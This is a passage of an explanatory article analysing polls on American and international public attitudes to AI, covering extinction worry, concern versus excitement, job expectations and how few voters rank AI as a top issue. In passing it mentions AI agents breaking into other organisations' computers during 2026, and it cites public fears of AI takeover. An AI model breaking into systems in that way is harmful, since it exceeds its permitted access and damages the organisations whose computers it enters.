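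Monmouth's margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023. The margin for the difference between the two polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points. The 2023 margin includes the effect of the sample design, but the 2015 margin does not. Scaling up the 2015 margin in proportion raises the result to about 7.7 points, so the 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

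Monmouth did the 2023 interviews two months after the release of ChatGPT but before the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, so neither of those can have caused the rise. Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings and ChatGPT may each have contributed, but two polls eight years apart can't separate their effects. Greater awareness of AI does not explain the rise by itself, because although the share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments grew from 12 to 35 per cent, in both years they were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

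The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good hardly changed between 1987 and 2023. Another pollster found 39 per cent in 1987, and Monmouth, asking the same question, found 42 per cent in 2015 and 41 per cent in 2023. So a large minority expected AI to be harmful long before deep learning succeeded. The share of optimists fell from 20 per cent in 1987 to 11 per cent in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2023.

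The polling company YouGov has asked a blunter question more often, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov first asked it in 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent of 1,989 in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), from 20 November, and 36 per cent of 1,110 about a year later, as MarketingProfs reported. Concern rose again between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Concern therefore fell before it rose, though someone who saw only Monmouth's two polls would probably infer a steady climb.

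The later rise was also uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Extinction would affect both groups, so some people may now be answering based on their opinion of whoever is in charge of AI. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and his supporters may be less inclined to call AI a danger.

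Three polls from 2026 show how much responses about AI and human extinction depend on the wording of the question. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, 33 per cent of respondents to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll saw a *high risk* of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought extinction from AI *likely*. These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely.

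The 18-point gap between Monmouth's 55 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent can't measure the size of any change in public worry, because the two pollsters asked different questions. The questions are close in meaning, though, and worry may well have grown after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

Most of these people fear human misuse of AI more than an AI takeover. Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves.

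### Concern, excitement and jobs

The Pew Research Center has the longest-running series of frequent polls, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its latest wave, from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9 per cent were more excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

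The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in early August 2023, and has since moved only within the margin of error. It was 37 per cent in 2021, but Pew worded the question differently that year, so that figure is less comparable. The December interviews began less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the August ones followed the pause letter, Hinton's interviews and the extinction statement. The 14-point rise could therefore be a response to ChatGPT, the warnings or both.

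Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has risen sharply among young adults and fallen sharply among people aged 50 to 64. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern among adults under 30 rising from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Adults under 30 used to be the least concerned age group and are now among the most concerned, though many of them use chatbots.

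Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a fall followed by a rise, like YouGov's series. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

Expectations about jobs have more clearly worsened. In Pew's polls, the share who think AI will lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expect fewer job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63 per cent expected fewer jobs. Much of the increase may therefore have come before September 2025.

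| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change in points | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll: worried that AI could threaten the human race | 44% (2015) | 55% (Jan. 2023) | +11 | 7.7 |
| Monmouth University Poll: AI would do more harm than good | 42% (2015) | 41% (Jan. 2023) | −1 | 7.7 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (2023) | 36% (late 2024) | −10 | 3 |
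| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% (Dec. 2022) | 52% (Aug. 2023) | +14 | 2.5 |
| Pew Research Center: the same | 52% (Aug. 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 | 4.4 |
| Pew Research Center: fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) | +7 | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: fewer job opportunities | 56% (Apr. 2025) | 70% (Mar. 2026) | +14 | 4.4 |

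(The margins are approximate. Pew's assume that its earlier waves were as precise as the latest, Gallup's and Quinnipiac's assume 1,000 respondents in each poll, and YouGov's leaves out the effect of weighting.)

The share of Americans who told Monmouth that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy barely changed, from 72 per cent in 2015 to 73 per cent in 2023. Monmouth specified no date for such machines, whereas Pew asks about AI over the next 20 years. Most Americans had apparently accepted years ago that a thinking machine would be bad for workers. The newer polls may show that more of them now expect these effects to happen.

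### What people expect, and when

People can dislike AI without expecting much of it. A patient, for example, might worry that a machine doctor would be bad at its job. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans how AI compares with people at various tasks, including driving, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. In both surveys, they thought AI did worse than people on every task. More of them said in 2026 that AI drives or gives medical advice about as well as a person, but the share who thought it does better hardly changed. That share rose only for helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 per cent.

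The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public what level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Good's ultraintelligent machine would presumably belong near the top. The institute asked the question first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Over those nine months of rapid progress in AI, the average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

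The public also expected slower progress on software tasks. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

All three groups were probably too cautious. The record was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If it doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo had adopted that spring, it would reach eight hours in about ten months, in early 2027. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

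These answers do not show when the public expects AGI. The question was about a programming test that few people outside the field have reason to follow, and the institute's 2050 date for AGI came from its experts. Someone who thinks AI will be slow to master long programming jobs could still expect AGI soon if their standard for AGI is easier to meet than outperforming nine in ten professionals.

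The institute's survey suggests that the public now expects advanced AI later than experts do, but only for one skill. It does not show that the public once expected it sooner than experts did. To establish that expectations reversed, someone would need to have asked both groups about the same machine, in the same words, in an earlier year and again now. The exact wording matters because AI researchers gave very different answers about tasks and jobs.

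The public is less impressed by AI than the experts are, and less hopeful about it. In the institute's survey, 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. Almost half the public and nearly three quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems. But about two thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

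### Hopes and fears in other countries

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Respondents described in their own words how AI made them feel. Coders sorted the answers into 92 categories, including "AI takes over", and the researchers combined most of these into the four groups in the title. An answer could belong to more than one group, such as both useful and worrying.

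The mix of these four feelings varied by country, but hopes for better healthcare and worries about privacy and jobs were widespread. The largest group of respondents said the overall effect on society could be good or bad, depending on what happens.

Kelley and colleagues also describe the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which 41 per cent of respondents expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years and 30 per cent expected mostly harm. People in Asia were more favourable than people in the West. Part of such a gap may come from how pollsters find respondents. In the eight-country study, online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria over-represented city dwellers, and the Indian sample was 70 per cent male with an average age of 30. Market researchers also know Indian panels for giving agreeable answers, so Kelley and colleagues warn against taking the optimism there at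 face value.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented people in Britain with eight common stories about AI. According to Kelley and colleagues, a large majority of the stories drew more concern than excitement. Films probably supply some of these stories. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of a list of films about AI that included *The Terminator*. Newspapers are a less likely source of the concern, at least in America, since the *New York Times* had printed more optimistic than pessimistic articles about AI for thirty years.

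British opinion was still gloomy in April 2026. Of 2,000 people aged 16 or over, 41 per cent said they were afraid of AI and 24 per cent agreed that it was positive for humanity, according to King's College London (2026). A YouGov survey of several Western countries found that people in the English-speaking ones were more negative about AI than western Europeans, but few people in any country expected it to wipe out humanity. Given a list of causes of human extinction, 9 to 16 per cent of people in each country put robots or AI among the three most likely, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war.

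The figures for Asia, Africa and South America all date from before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether people there became more worried at the same time as Americans did.

### How few people put AI first

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, and most did so for the environment and the economy. As in the experiments on extinction headlines, respondents could rate every concern highly without having to choose between them.

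Few voters rank AI among the most important issues, even if they think it is likely to cause human extinction. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but most of them, 25 per cent of all voters, did not name it. Only about 2 per cent of voters therefore both thought extinction likely and named AI. The other 4 per cent who named it must have had different reasons, such as jobs.

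Jain's title says these voters "don't care", but the result doesn't show that. The extinction they have in mind may be centuries away, or they may think they can't prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the Associated Press poll, mentioned *The Terminator* and then said he had no way to control what happened. Few Americans in that poll thought either main party was better at handling AI, and a voter who sees no difference between the parties on an issue has little reason to vote on it. Some people may also say "likely" to express dislike of AI rather than to make a forecast.

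Gallup sets a stricter test by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list of answers. In July 2026 it interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 4 points. Gallup (2026) reports that 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 12 per cent named immigration. Fewer than one in 200 gave an answer Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology". That share had not exceeded 1 per cent in any month that year, and Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*, shows that it was still no higher in September, after the summer's break-ins.

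This category may miss some worry about AI. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately. But only 1 to 3 per cent gave that answer in the first seven months of 2026, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the total for AI would remain far below that for immigration.

People who follow AI closely overestimated public concern about it. In a forecasting contest for 2025, participants predicted AI's test scores, AI companies' revenue and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll. The median forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026).

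The participants had come mainly through the newsletter and social-media posts of AI Digest, which ran the contest, and they tended to have short timelines and to see a high risk of catastrophe, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. They probably know many people who talk about AI every day, and may easily mistake their friends' interest for the public's. Several members of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, nevertheless did better than most on this question.
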